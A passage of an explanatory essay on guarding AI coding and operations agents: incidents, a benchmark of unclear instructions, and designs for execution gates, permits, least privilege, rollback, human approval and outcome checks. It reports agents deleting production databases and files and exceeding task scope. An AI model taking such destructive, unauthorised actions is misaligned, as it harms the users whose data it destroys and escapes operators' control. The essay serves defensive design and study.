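The confession also overstates the breach of the safety rule it quotes. That rule prohibits destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, so deleting a cloud volume violates its spirit but not its wording.

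### Two cases that rest on users' posts

In July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a personal website. The developer had connected the agent directly to the production database and let it run commands and fix problems unsupervised, according to a Russian news report on the post, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026).

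The command at fault was `prisma migrate diff`. Prisma manages a database's structure, and `diff` compares two versions of that structure, so the command appears to change nothing. But for some comparisons, Prisma needs a spare "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds from a folder of recorded changes. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database, and Prisma emptied it.

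The reset affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The folder of recorded changes was out of date and lacked two of the tables, so those disappeared completely. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources. The agent reported the damage itself and took the blame, so the developer at least learned of the problem quickly.

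The evidence for the other case is weaker. In September 2026, a developer claimed that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The claim comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and the cause is still unclear. If the claim is accurate, Claude Code deleted an average of about 470 files per second, too fast for a person watching the screen to save many of them.

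### Why incident reports give no failure rate

Incident reports aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because they cover only some of the harmful runs and don't give the total number of runs. Three incidents would mean a rate of one in a thousand if agents had done 3,000 comparable runs, and one in a million if they had done three million.

The first number is unreliable too. A founder whose customers can't find their bookings has a reason to post about it, but someone who loses an afternoon's work may tell nobody. Companies may keep serious cases private, and near misses leave little evidence. Some of the posts that do appear may be exaggerated or invented.

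These problems carry over into incident registers. The AI Incident Database lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, based on three reports, and mentions the recovery. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated 27 April, records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". The 30-hour figure probably comes from Crane's timeline, but his customers were already working from the old backup by the end of that timeline. Neither register counts sessions where nothing went wrong.

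For the same reason, the reports can't show which model is most dangerous. Claude models appear in all three cases above, but they are among the most widely used models for coding. Agents from other vendors, including Replit and Google, have caused similar damage.

### A benchmark of unclear instructions

A controlled test can count every run, including the harmless ones. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, which measures what agents do when an honest instruction leaves something out. It has 69 kinds of task from DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software, such as deleting old code branches, restarting a service and silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a known software flaw or a tool's documented behaviour.

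Ji and colleagues wrote one fully explicit instruction for each task, then varied it in three ways:

- Intent had four levels, from a clearly stated action to wording that left the agent to judge whether it should act at all.
- The target had four levels, from a uniquely named object to a phrase such as "the old one", which fitted several.
- The possible damage had two levels, a contained setting or a shared production system where a mistake would spread.

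This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 instructions. All versions of a task had the same environment and correct action, so only the wording could explain a change in behaviour. The agents worked in isolated containers and could act without approval. They used real versions of some programs, such as git, and imitations of larger services.

After each run, fixed rules compared the environment with its earlier state. An agent was counted as crossing a boundary if it changed the wrong object, did more than the task required, or both. For instance, it could delete the right branch with a needlessly destructive command. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent did what was intended and nothing more.

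| Agent and model | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Crossed a boundary, among runs with an action | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

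All five combinations crossed a boundary more often than they succeeded safely. They crossed one in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, or 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted. The paper's summary wrongly presents the higher range as a share of all runs.

Naming the target reduced the violations most. When the instruction identified the target uniquely, 67.9% of the runs in which the agents acted were safe successes. With the vaguest description of the target, 8.6% were, and the agents changed a wrong object in 75.1%. Stating the intent more clearly helped less, raising safe successes from 29.4% to 50.9%.

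The agents acted almost as often when the possible damage was greater, in 64.0% of runs on a shared production system compared with 65.5% in a contained setting. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent has an obvious question to ask when the target is missing, but not when the only problem is danger.

Ji and colleagues also recommend a harness with a built-in way for the model to ask the user questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in its maker's own harness as in OpenCode, but it crossed boundaries in nearly the same share of runs. The researchers propose other measures, such as training models to hesitate and having the operating system block destructive calls, but did not test them.

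How often agents exceeded the task's scope also depended on the kind of system. They did so in 14.4% of runs on issue tracking and similar work, but in 59.8% on deployment and traffic control, the group most similar to restarting nginx. The rate was 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, although the paper is inconsistent about whether that group contains seven kinds of task or three.

These rates don't predict how often an agent would cause damage in real use. Only one instruction in 32 was fully explicit, and a real operator may write clearer instructions, add context or require approval. Haiku and Codex-5.1-mini are also their makers' smaller models. Stronger models might do better, though the model in the PocketOS case was a flagship at the time.

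### Would a panel have caught the mistakes?

These incidents and the benchmark involved no panel, so what follows is inference. It assumes that every panel member would have seen the same evidence as the single agent.

The PocketOS agent and the Opus 5 agent both acted on the wrong target. The PocketOS request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits that did not show it was in production. A panel of five models would probably have missed the problem unless the harness looked up the volume. The panel would have had a better chance of catching the mistake in the Prisma command, because the production address appeared next to an option that Prisma uses for a disposable database. Its members would still have needed to know what Prisma does with that option, and models may well share gaps in such knowledge.

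A panel would help most by catching unverified assumptions. Each member can notice when the log contains no command that checks what a volume holds. If the voting rule gives any weight to a single objection, one might be enough to have the harness run the check. I expect a reviewer told to look for unchecked assumptions to notice a missing check more reliably than five copies of a model that only propose the next step.

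The outdated folder in the Prisma case was a stale reading, although it worsened the loss and did not start it. A panel that read only the folder would probably have missed the problem, because nothing in the folder showed that two tables were missing. Comparing the folder with the live database would have shown the difference at once.

Voting could make matters worse when the instruction is unclear. In the benchmark, agents given the vaguest targets avoided a wrong object in only about a quarter of the runs in which they acted. If three members each had an independent 25% chance of choosing correctly, a majority would be right only 16% of the time. If all three chose differently, though, the lack of a majority would be a good reason to ask the user. Ji and colleagues count PocketOS as a case of unclear instructions, but Crane's account does not give the wording, and both he and Railway say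 nobody asked for a deletion.

The PocketOS agent also had more permission than it needed, and a panel could not have seen how much more. Even Crane did not know that a token for managing domains could delete a volume. Panel members might still have refused because the token came from an unrelated file. A panel would also have had little reason to question the broad access in the Opus 5 case, because the developer had granted it deliberately. Limiting access would protect the data even if every member voted wrongly.

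Finally, PocketOS could not recover on its own. Railway's manual contained the warning about backups, but an agent working on a login problem had no particular reason to read it, and neither did a panel following the same task. A specialised backup reviewer, of the kind He and Yu used, would probably have checked where the other copies were.

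## What should stand between the chosen command and the machine?

Even a careful panel will sometimes choose a bad command, so an operator needs protection that doesn't depend on the vote. Much of it belongs in the execution gate. Suppose the five models have chosen `systemctl restart nginx`. The gate can turn that choice into a narrowly defined action, issue a permit for it, check that the server is still in the state the panel based its vote on, and run the action under an account that can do little else.

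### Replacing the text with a named action

If the gate passes the panel's text straight to a shell, it first has to work out everything the text might do. It is simpler to use a typed tool and have the panel fill in fields:

- Action: `restart_service`
- Service: `nginx`
- Host: `web-1`

The gate checks each value against a list the operator wrote and rejects any value that isn't on it. It then runs `systemctl` with those values as arguments, without going through a shell. If a model enters `nginx; rm -r /var/log` as the service, the gate rejects it because no service on the list has that name. A shell would have treated the text after the semicolon as a second command and run the deletion.

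Restricting the model to a fixed menu of named actions prevents hidden extra commands, but the model can still issue a valid restart at the wrong moment, and it can't do anything that isn't on the menu. An operator could start with actions that Bilal and colleagues class as low-risk, which can be reversed by a well-tested method, and leave out changes such as restructuring a database, whose side effects may appear much later.

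Whether an action is allowed often depends on facts, such as how many visitors are connected. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual book by an IBM engineer, requires permission to rest only on facts measured or signed by a component other than the agent. The agent's statements may make the rules stricter but never looser. So if the panel reports that nobody is using the site, the gate should count the connections itself. Low confidence in the panel could be a reason to ask a person, but high confidence would not waive any check.

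### A permit for one exact action

Checking an action is of little use if something can alter it afterwards. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, presents a control layer that ties each permit to one exact action:

1. It converts the proposal to a standard form, so that the order of the fields makes no difference.
2. It computes a hash of that form, a short code that in practice changes whenever the action does.
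3. It applies the operator's policy to the action and the current state, and returns permit, defer or deny. The same inputs always give the same answer.
4. If the answer is permit, it signs a permit that contains the hash and has an expiry time.
5. The program that carries out actions refuses any request without a valid permit for that hash.

If faulty software replaced `nginx` with the database service's name after the check, the hash would no longer match, and the database would keep running.

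Faramesh denies an action if the gate crashes, has no policy for the action or runs out of time. This keeps unchecked commands off the server, but a broken gate also blocks repairs. Goujon's remedy is to issue limited permissions in advance, such as one restart of nginx in the next hour, which a local component can check while the central control system is down. He excludes highly critical and irreversible actions.

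Fatmi tested a prototype on a single workstation. Half of the decisions took no more than 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than 9.61. None of 10,000 direct calls without a permit succeeded, and a million duplicate requests caused no double execution. The 99.93% coverage he reports in normal running doesn't fit these results, because he defines coverage so that it falls below 100% only when actions execute without a valid permit. He attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests introduced deliberately in the test, so he may have counted refused attempts as executions.

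Fatmi's standard form also needs care with shell commands. In his example, it drops a trailing space from the text of an email. If it ignored spaces in shell text, it could give two different deletions the same hash, which is another reason to use named fields. The system also runs each hash only once, so it might skip a legitimate second restart the next day unless the action includes something new, such as an incident number.

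None of this establishes that restarting nginx is a good idea. Fatmi explicitly leaves that question out of scope.

### Changes between the vote and the restart

A permit fixes which action may run, but the host can still change while the panel deliberates. For example, a colleague may save a broken configuration file that would keep nginx from restarting.

In *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026) require a system to check an action again before committing it if the version of the recorded state has changed since the first check. On the web server, the harness could store a hash of nginx's configuration, the time the service last started and the age of the disk reading when the panel votes. The gate would read them again just before the restart. If the configuration had changed, the panel would vote again. If the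 colleague had already restarted nginx, the panel might have nothing left to do.

Nasiri and colleagues also require a lasting record of the intended action before any outside effect begins. If the harness crashes during the restart, the record shows that the restart may have happened, which matters for deciding whether to try again. They have not tested these requirements on a working system.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security flaws, all since fixed, from three agent products. In twelve, the user's approval did not cover what the agent then did. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of a script. Two widely used toolkits for building agents, LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, also run approved calls without rechecking the approval or the outside state.

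His remedy is to require one complete and current justification at the moment of the change. Checking each part separately is not enough. Suppose a person approves restarting nginx with version 7 of the configuration. A colleague then saves version 8, and someone approves a restart with that version but withdraws the approval a minute later. A check for any live approval would pass because nobody withdrew the approval for version 7. A separate check for any approval that names the current version would also pass because the withdrawn approval names version 8. Both checks would pass even though no live approval covers restarting nginx with version 8.

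Models are unlikely to notice on their own that an action is no longer authorised. Santos-Grueiro gave five models instructions that stated the authorisation rule, then changed an approval or some other condition during the task. Without a notice of the change, all five usually finished the task anyway, even when they could have found out by reading the current status. Timely notices prevented nearly all unauthorised changes by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

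In a set of coding tasks, a researcher withdrew the approval for publishing to production without telling the agent. A publishing service that checked only the code and its destination let through all twelve unauthorised releases by the three stronger models, while a service that also checked the approval let through none. In eleven of those twelve cases, the agent then published to staging, which its instructions named as a fallback and for which it had separate approval. A refusal therefore need not end the work if the operator has provided a safe alternative.

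The guarantee requires the check and the change to happen as a single operation. `systemctl` has no option to restart nginx only if its configuration still has a certain hash, so a short gap remains between the check and the restart. If every configuration tool used the same lock, none of them could change the file during that gap, but a person with root access still could.

### An account that can do little else

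The principle of least privilege is to give each program only the permissions its task needs. The part of the gate that restarts nginx can have its own account. A rule in `sudo`, a program that lets one account run chosen commands with another's permissions, can allow that account only `systemctl restart nginx`. If every earlier check fails, the worst this account can do is restart nginx. The token in the PocketOS case violated this principle because it was created for managing web domains but also let its holder delete a database.

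The models' own account must not have the rule that allows restarting nginx, or a panel of models with a shell could restart it directly and bypass the gate. For the same reason, the gate should not run inside the agent's process. Fatmi allows it to run there because this is fast, but notes that doing so assumes the host has not been compromised.

Even this narrow permission can do harm if the panel uses it every minute. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage Kubernetes systems, limits how many changes the agent can make in a given period. It also includes a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and hands the incident to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated refusals, or when a change does not improve the signal that prompted it. On the web server, the circuit breaker would stop a panel that kept restarting nginx while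 the disk stayed full.

### A time limit and a record

A time limit keeps a hung command from holding up the next decision, but it does not always stop the work the command started. For example, if the gate kills `systemctl` after 60 seconds, the restart continues because the service manager is carrying it out. The gate should then record the outcome as unknown, because recording a failure could lead the panel to order another restart.

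The record should contain the candidates and votes, the evidence and its age, the exact action, the policy version, any human approval, the start and end times, the output and the exit status. It should be kept on another machine because this one's disk is nearly full and a later command might delete its logs. Faramesh also includes a hash of each entry in the next one, so anyone who checks the sequence can detect a later edit. The record lets people find out which safeguard failed after a bad restart, though it won't prevent one.

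### Dry runs, sandboxes and the real host

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. For the log deletion, the gate can run `find` to list the matching files, show that list to the panel, and later delete only the files on it. Any file that starts to match after the vote stays on the disk. A restart has no dry run. The closest substitute is nginx's configuration test, `nginx -t`, but nginx can pass it and still fail to start, for instance because another program has taken its network port.

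The panel can use a sandbox to run a script it doesn't trust, or to try a repair on a copy of the server. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a system for responding to cyberattacks, tries each containment measure on a copy of the network first. The trial run is meant to catch mistakes such as isolating the only server that translates web addresses, which would cut off everything that depends on it.

Testing a command on a copy of the machine is reliable only to the extent that the copy matches the real one. For example, nginx might restart without trouble on a copy of the web server with a half-empty disk and no visitors, but fail on the real machine. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, warns that if nobody updates the copy after the real equipment changes, actions will be approved for infrastructure that no longer exists. He recommends comparing the copy's predictions with what then happens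 on the real system.

The repair also has to reach the real server, because if the panel restarts nginx in a sandbox that blocks every outside effect, the public site will stay down. *SHIELDS* (2026), a system that tightens a computer's security settings, therefore lets one agent run commands and edit files directly on the target host. Two other agents review its proposed fixes, but they are language models too, so their approval can't replace a gate with fixed rules. On the web server, the panel could experiment freely in a sandbox and then submit the repair as a named action.

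### What rollback can restore

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state, usually from a saved copy called a snapshot. Before the restart, the gate can save the last working nginx configuration file. If nginx fails to start, the gate restores that file and starts nginx again.

Restoring a snapshot of the whole machine is riskier, because it also erases all data written since the snapshot, including customers' orders. On file systems such as Btrfs and ZFS, a snapshot also keeps the contents of files deleted after it was taken, so deleting old logs frees no space until someone deletes the snapshot too. If the disk is 96% full, it is better to copy the logs to another machine, check the copy, and then delete them.

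*SENTINEL-RL* requires the agent to write a reversal script for every action it proposes, so that a person can undo the action with one click. This makes the agent plan the reversal in advance, but an untested script may not work. The system also classes cutting off a user's live session as reversible. The user can log in again but may lose unsaved work. Similarly, a visitor who is filling in an order form when nginx restarts may lose what they have entered.

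Rollback can't undo some effects. A message that has reached customers stays in their inboxes. If a command prints a password into the input of an outside company's model, changing the password limits later misuse but doesn't undo the disclosure. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee likewise excludes information already disclosed. Deleting a backup removes the means of rollback, so backups should be stored where the panel's account can't delete them.

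### Asking a person

*VIGIL* (Ahuja, Kordjazi and colleagues, 2026) tested a mixture of automatic rules and human consent in an assistant for employees' computers. A fixed policy classifies every state-changing command as low, moderate or high risk. Low-risk commands run automatically. Before running a moderate-risk command, the assistant explains its purpose and likely effect and asks the user for consent. The policy blocks high-risk commands.

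The pilot ran for ten weeks on 100 Windows computers and recorded 153 sessions. The assistant made 1,586 diagnostic tool calls, of which 95.3% worked. An automated evaluation of the 60 sessions that resembled past support cases estimated that users could resolve 82% of them themselves. Neither figure measures how many repairs succeeded. The 23 people who completed the survey gave the system 4.29 out of 5 for trust, and several of the eight who left comments wanted it to have wider permissions.

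These results don't include how many commands fell into each class or how often users consented, so we can't tell whether the policy or the users stopped anything harmful. The pilot does show that people will use such a system at work.

A human approver is most useful when they know something the models don't, such as that a colleague is editing the configuration or that a sale starts in five minutes. The request also has to give them enough information to judge the command. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) proposes a confirmation that lists the exact action with all its arguments, the context it needs and its important consequences, and is valid for only one execution. In one of its examples, a booking action forfeits $152, but the amount isn't in the action's arguments. Similarly, "restart nginx on web-1" doesn't mention the 40 visitors it would disconnect. The approver should see that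 number, the result of the configuration test and the age of the disk reading.

An approver is less likely to read requests carefully when they are frequent. If 100 commands a day need approval and 99 are harmless, the approver soon learns that "yes" is nearly always right and may stop reading. Approval then adds a delay and a record of consent, but little protection.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys ways to reduce the number of approval requests. Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and sandboxed Claude Code can limit these requests to operations that would leave the sandbox. Other systems combine related actions into one request, or let the user choose "always allow". But users can more easily miss a dangerous command in a batch of ten, and a hurried click on "always allow" gives standing permission.

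There is little evidence on how people respond to approval requests. Goujon cites a survey by Dynatrace, a software company, in which people verified 69% of the decisions that agents made, but this figure doesn't show how often they approved or what they caught. An operator could measure both by occasionally sending the approver a harmful request that the gate will block whatever the approver decides. Goujon regards a validation step that never refuses anything as a warning sign, and it seems reasonable to regard a person who never refuses anything the same way.

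Approval should not override the gate's other checks. Faramesh adds a person's approval to the state and then evaluates the action again. Nasiri and colleagues have the same rule. If a colleague breaks the configuration while the restart is waiting for approval, the gate should refuse the restart even if someone then approves it.

### Letting some actions run unattended

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that repairs networks at a major cloud provider and gains authority as its record improves. Malik works in Microsoft's cloud networking group. His levels differ from those of Zhao and colleagues, who put human-approved actions at level 3.

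| Malik's level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, advisory | Suggests actions | Carry them out |
| 1, supervised | Carries out actions | Approve them beforehand |
| 2, monitored | Carries out actions | Review them afterwards |
| 3, autonomous | Handles approved kinds of incident | Take no part in those incidents |
| 4, self-improving | Also refines its own procedures | Role not specified |

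The system classifies actions as read-only, low-risk, high-risk or destructive. Before a repair, it works out which services and customers a failure would affect and whether other equipment could take over. If the possible damage exceeds a set limit, it blocks the repair and calls a person. It saves each device's configuration before changing it, and restores it automatically if checks after the change fail.

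The system needs sustained good results on measures such as success rate, unnecessary actions, rollbacks and human overrides to rise a level. Too many failures with one kind of incident lower its level for that kind. For critical decisions, several independent model runs must also agree, and then fixed rules check the plan. This is close to a panel with a gate, but Malik does not report how much the agreement contributes.

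He reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood incidents without human help, and that repair times fell from hours to minutes. Fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary, and none of those affected customers. But he doesn't give the number of incidents or a controlled comparison, and the incidents that people handled may have been harder. His claim of no critical incidents is also hard to judge without knowing how many actions the system took.

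Goujon proposes a simpler limit that lets an action run unattended only if the operator can reverse it in less than five minutes. Someone must designate a saved state or a tested way to compensate before the action runs. Anything else goes to a person, however minor it seems. The five minutes are a design target, not a finding, and are counted from detection to recovery. A harmful change that nobody notices for three days could still meet the limit, so each action also needs a prompt check afterward.

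The nginx restart could qualify if the gate has saved a working configuration and somebody has practised restoring it, although restoring it won't recover form data that a visitor lost in the restart. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes stricter rules, under which agents can read freely in production but need approval to make changes there, and cannot delete anything.

### What waiting costs

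Operators can object that such limits prolong outages. If nginx stops at three in the morning and the person on call takes ten minutes to respond, waiting for approval adds ten minutes to the outage. Malik reports a fall from hours to minutes, which, if it holds up, suggests that unattended repair can save a lot of time.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out criteria for automating decisions, compares the time available with the time a competent person needs for a review. On the web server, 4% of the disk is free. If free space falls by one percentage point every ten minutes, the operator has 40 minutes, which is enough for a ten-minute review. If it falls by one point a minute, the disk will be full before the review ends. The choice is then between letting the software act alone and not automating the action. The paper treats reversibility as the most important criterion,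 because an error that people can undo is only a setback.

A rough calculation shows when approval is worth the wait. Let p be the chance that a proposed command is harmful, d the share of harmful commands that the approver stops, H the harm from one, and w the cost of waiting. Ignoring harmless commands that the approver refuses, approval is worthwhile if

p × d × H > w

Suppose, with invented values, that p = 2%, d = 50%, and a bad restart would add 30 minutes to the outage. Approval then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 30 = 0.3 minutes of outage on average, far less than the ten minutes that waiting for it adds while the site is down. If nginx is still serving most visitors, waiting does almost no harm, and asking is sensible.

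Suppose the company would accept 2,000 minutes of outage to avoid wrongly deleting the only copy of the logs. Approval then saves 20 minutes on average, twice the time it takes. If a tired approver stops only 10% of harmful requests, the saving falls to four minutes, less than the time approval takes, although the deletion is just as dangerous. The operator should then send the approver fewer requests or forbid the deletion, rather than let it run unattended.

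### Safeguards for each class of command

The following table is a synthesis of the designs and arguments above. Apparently nobody has tested this combination as a whole.

| Class of command | Example | Run unattended? | Before it runs | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads ordinary state | `df -h /var` | Yes | Limit the paths, output and running time | Stop the command |
| Reads secrets | Printing a file that holds a password | No | Remove the secret from the output, or refuse | Replace the password |
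| Changes state reversibly | Restarting nginx | Only with a tested way back within minutes | Named action, permit, fresh check of the host, limit on repeats | Restore the working configuration, then call a person if nginx still fails |
| Changes state irreversibly | Deleting old logs | No | Exact list of files, a verified copy elsewhere, human approval | Restore the copy |
| Changes who may do what | Letting every account edit nginx's configuration | No | Human approval that shows who gains access | Reset the permission and look for changes made meanwhile |
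| Acts outside the host | Emailing customers, or deleting a cloud volume | No | Human approval of the exact recipients or target, and a narrow credential | Send a correction, or restore a separate backup |
| Has an unknown effect | A script that nobody has read | No | Refuse it, or try it in a sandbox | Discard the sandbox |

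## When has a command succeeded?

Several safeguards around the gate depend on knowing whether the last command worked. A circuit breaker counts failed repairs, and a rollback starts when a change goes wrong. Because "success" covers several separate facts, a harness that relies on the exit status alone will sometimes undo a good repair or leave a bad one in place.

### Seven facts about one command

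Suppose the gate has permitted `systemctl restart nginx`. A full record of what followed has seven fields:

| Field | Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | Did the gate permit this exact command? | The gate's signed permit |
| Started | Did the program begin to run? | A process number, or a log on the host |
| Ended | Has it stopped running? | The host's list of processes |
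| Exit status | What number did it return? | The shell |
| Intended effect | Is nginx running again? | A measurement separate from the command |
| Problem solved | Can visitors use the site? | A page request from another machine |
| No other harm | Is everything else intact? | Checks on a list of things that should not change |

The exit status field holds a number or "none received". Every other field holds "yes", "no" or "unknown", and stays "unknown" until there is evidence. Without "unknown", the software would have to record missing evidence as "yes" or "no".

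The fields can conflict. A command can return an error after doing most of its work, and nginx may be running because a colleague started it, even though the panel's command never ran. If a command started without authorisation, something has bypassed the gate, which is more urgent than the state of nginx. When the gate refuses a command and the command never starts, the gate has worked, so the refusal should not count as a failed repair.

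### What the exit status leaves out

Each program's developers decide what its non-zero exit codes mean. According to GNU, `grep`, which searches text, returns 0 if it selects a line, 1 if it selects none and 2 if an error occurs. If the panel searches nginx's error log for "No space left" and gets 1, the search worked and the log contains no such line, which is some evidence against the full disk as the cause. A harness that reports every non-zero exit code as a failure would hide that evidence.

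`grep` can also return 0 despite an error. With the option `-q`, which suppresses output, it returns 0 whenever it finds a matching line, so a search through twenty logs may return 0 even though `grep` could not open some of them.

`systemctl status nginx` returns 0 if the service is running and normally 3 if it has stopped or failed. On the example server, a successful status check would return a non-zero exit code.

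Pipelines, which feed one program's output into another, can hide real failures. Suppose the panel copies nginx's logs to a backup machine before deleting them:

`tar -c /var/log/nginx | ssh backup 'cat > nginx-logs.tar'`

By default, Bash returns only the status of the last part of a pipeline. If `tar` can't read half the files, it reports an error, but `ssh` sends the rest and the line returns 0. The panel might then delete the only complete copy. The Bash setting `pipefail` makes the line return a failure if any part fails, but it also causes false alarms. For example, `head -5` stops after five lines, and signal 13 can then end the program feeding it. The line returns 141, even though the panel received the five lines. A better approach is to record every part's status, which Bash keeps in the variable `PIPESTATUS`.

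The same problem occurs when one line contains several commands, because Bash returns the status of the last command it executed, according to GNU. `systemctl restart nginx; df -h /var` returns 0 if `df` works, even if nginx failed to start. Agents tend to chain commands, so this will happen often. Joining the commands with `&&` instead of a semicolon makes Bash stop at the first failure and return the failed command's status.

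The codes for commands that could not start or that a signal ended still leave questions open, as do the codes from `timeout` and `ssh`:

| Exit status | Usual meaning | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 124 | The command reached a time limit set with `timeout` | Whether it finished its work |
| 125 | `timeout` itself failed | Whether the command started |
| 126 | The shell or `timeout` found the command but could not run it | Whether earlier commands on the line ran |
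| 127 | The shell or `timeout` could not find the command | Whether earlier commands on the line ran |
| 137 | Signal 9, which a program cannot block, ended the command or `timeout` | Whether the command is still running |
| 143 | Signal 15, the ordinary request to stop, ended the command | How much it had done |
| 255 from `ssh` | The connection failed, or the remote command itself returned 255 | Whether the command ran |

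The exit status of `timeout` doesn't always show whether a command finished, was killed or is still running. GNU's manual page for the program, *23.6 timeout*, gives an example in which a command ignores the signal to stop and finishes normally, but `timeout` still returns 124, the status for a command that timed out. The status is 137 if signal 9 kills either the command or `timeout` itself, and in the second case the command may still be running. If a harness treats 137 as proof that a deletion has stopped, the command could still be deleting files.

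An exit status of 1 can mean that a program never started, because Bash returns a nonzero status without running the program if it can't open the program's output file. A program can also return 124 or 137 without having been timed out or killed. The harness should therefore treat exit statuses as clues to whether the command started and ended, and confirm them on the host when it matters.

### Four commands on the web server

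The following cases show how much a yes/no verdict can lose.

In the first, the panel runs `systemctl status nginx`. The output correctly describes the service as failed, and the exit status is 3.

In the second, the panel restarts nginx, which was down. The command returns 0, but the disk is still 96% full, and nginx fails again a minute later.

In the third, the panel deletes old compressed logs. The command returns 0, disk use falls to 70%, and the site works again. Three weeks later, the company needs those logs to trace a fraudulent order, and there is no other copy.

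In the fourth case, the harness runs on another machine and sends a restart command to the server through `ssh`. The connection drops and `ssh` exits with status 255, which doesn't indicate whether the restart happened.

| | Status reading | Restart | Log deletion | Lost connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Started | yes | yes | yes | unknown |
| Ended | yes | yes | yes | unknown |
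| Exit status | 3 | 0 | 0 | none received |
| Intended effect | yes | for one minute | yes | unknown |
| Problem solved | no | no | yes | unknown |
| No other harm | yes | yes | no | unknown |
| **Yes/no verdict from the exit status** | failure | success | success | failure |

The yes/no verdict is misleading in all three cases. After the status reading, the harness might repeat a command that had worked. After the restart, the panel might close the incident just before nginx fails again. After the lost connection, the harness might restart a server that has already recovered, disconnecting its visitors.

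The full record would not have immediately shown the harm from the deletion. For three weeks, "no other harm" should have stayed "unknown", because nobody had checked whether the company needed the logs. People must therefore be able to correct the record later, and each correction should include a date.

### Checking the outcome

An outcome check is a separate measurement of whether a command had its intended effect. The panel should state that effect before the command runs, ideally as part of the proposal it votes on. For the restart, the effect could be that the front page loads from another machine within 30 seconds and keeps loading for five minutes. If nobody writes this down first, a model that reads the output later can too easily accept whatever happened as success.

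The check should not depend on the same assumptions as the command. In the study by Bhandari and colleagues, the agent made this mistake when it checked its report against its own wrong labels. On the web server, `systemctl` may show nginx as active while visitors get errors because a firewall blocks them or the shop software behind nginx has crashed. Requesting a page from another machine tests the whole route. After a deletion, the harness also needs to run `df` again, because a running program can hold deleted files open and keep their disk space from being freed.

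How long to wait depends on how quickly the problem used to return. In the example, a check five seconds after the restart would pass, but a check after two minutes would fail. If nginx had instead been failing at random about once an hour, the chance of no failure in t hours would be e^(−t). An unrepaired server would then pass a five-minute check 92% of the time and a three-hour check 5% of the time.

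A harmful change would go on doing damage if the operator waited three hours before doing anything. The operator can use a quick check to decide whether to roll back and a later one to decide whether to close the incident. The record should give the time with each result, such as "yes after five minutes", because a plain "yes" could be taken to cover a longer period than anyone checked.

The harness also needs to check the machine's state before the command runs. If nginx was already answering visitors, its answers after the restart are no evidence that the restart helped. For the deletion, the harness can add up the sizes of the listed files. If they total 20 GB and free space rises by about 20 GB, the result is consistent with the intended deletion. If free space rises by 35 GB, the command may have deleted more than the panel intended, or another program may have removed files at the same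 time.

Harm elsewhere is harder to check. In their benchmark of unclear instructions, Ji and colleagues could compare each container with its earlier state because little else was changing inside it. On a live server, files change every second for ordinary reasons, so the operator can instead list what must survive, such as the backups, the configuration, the customers' orders and other running services. The record should list what the harness checked, because a check of the orders would not have revealed the missing logs.

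### Repeating a command

A command is idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. `systemctl start nginx` is nearly idempotent because it does nothing if nginx is already running. `systemctl restart nginx` is not, because every run can disconnect visitors, even if the server looks the same afterwards.

Small changes in wording can make a command safer to repeat. A command to delete the ten oldest logs removes twenty if it runs twice. If the command lists the ten files by name, the second run deletes nothing more, unless new files have taken those names. A command that adds a line to nginx's configuration leaves two copies if it runs twice, and nginx fails to start if certain settings appear twice. Checking for the line before adding it avoids this.

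Even an idempotent command can be wrong the second time. If a colleague stops nginx on purpose after the first attempt, a second `start` undoes that decision. When the outcome is unknown, the harness should therefore read the server's state before it retries anything. After the lost connection, it could proceed as follows:

1. Reconnect and request a page. If the site works, do not restart it.
2. Read when nginx last started, using the server's own clock. If the harness sent the command at 14:02:10 and nginx started at 14:02:11, the restart almost certainly ran.
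3. If nginx has not started since then, read the service's journal for a failed attempt and check whether a restart is still in progress.
4. If there is no sign of either, ask the gate for a new permit and try again.

A start time alone doesn't prove who restarted nginx, since a colleague may have done it in the same second. Who restarted it doesn't affect whether a second restart is needed, but the panel should not get credit for the repair on that evidence.

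Nasiri and colleagues require a record of intended actions. Such cases are easier to resolve if a small program on the server keeps this record. The program writes a line with the action's number before it starts the command, and another with the exit status when the command ends. If only the first line exists, the command is still running or something crashed. If the disk is too full to write the first line, the program must not start the command, because a missing line would then no longer show that the command never started.

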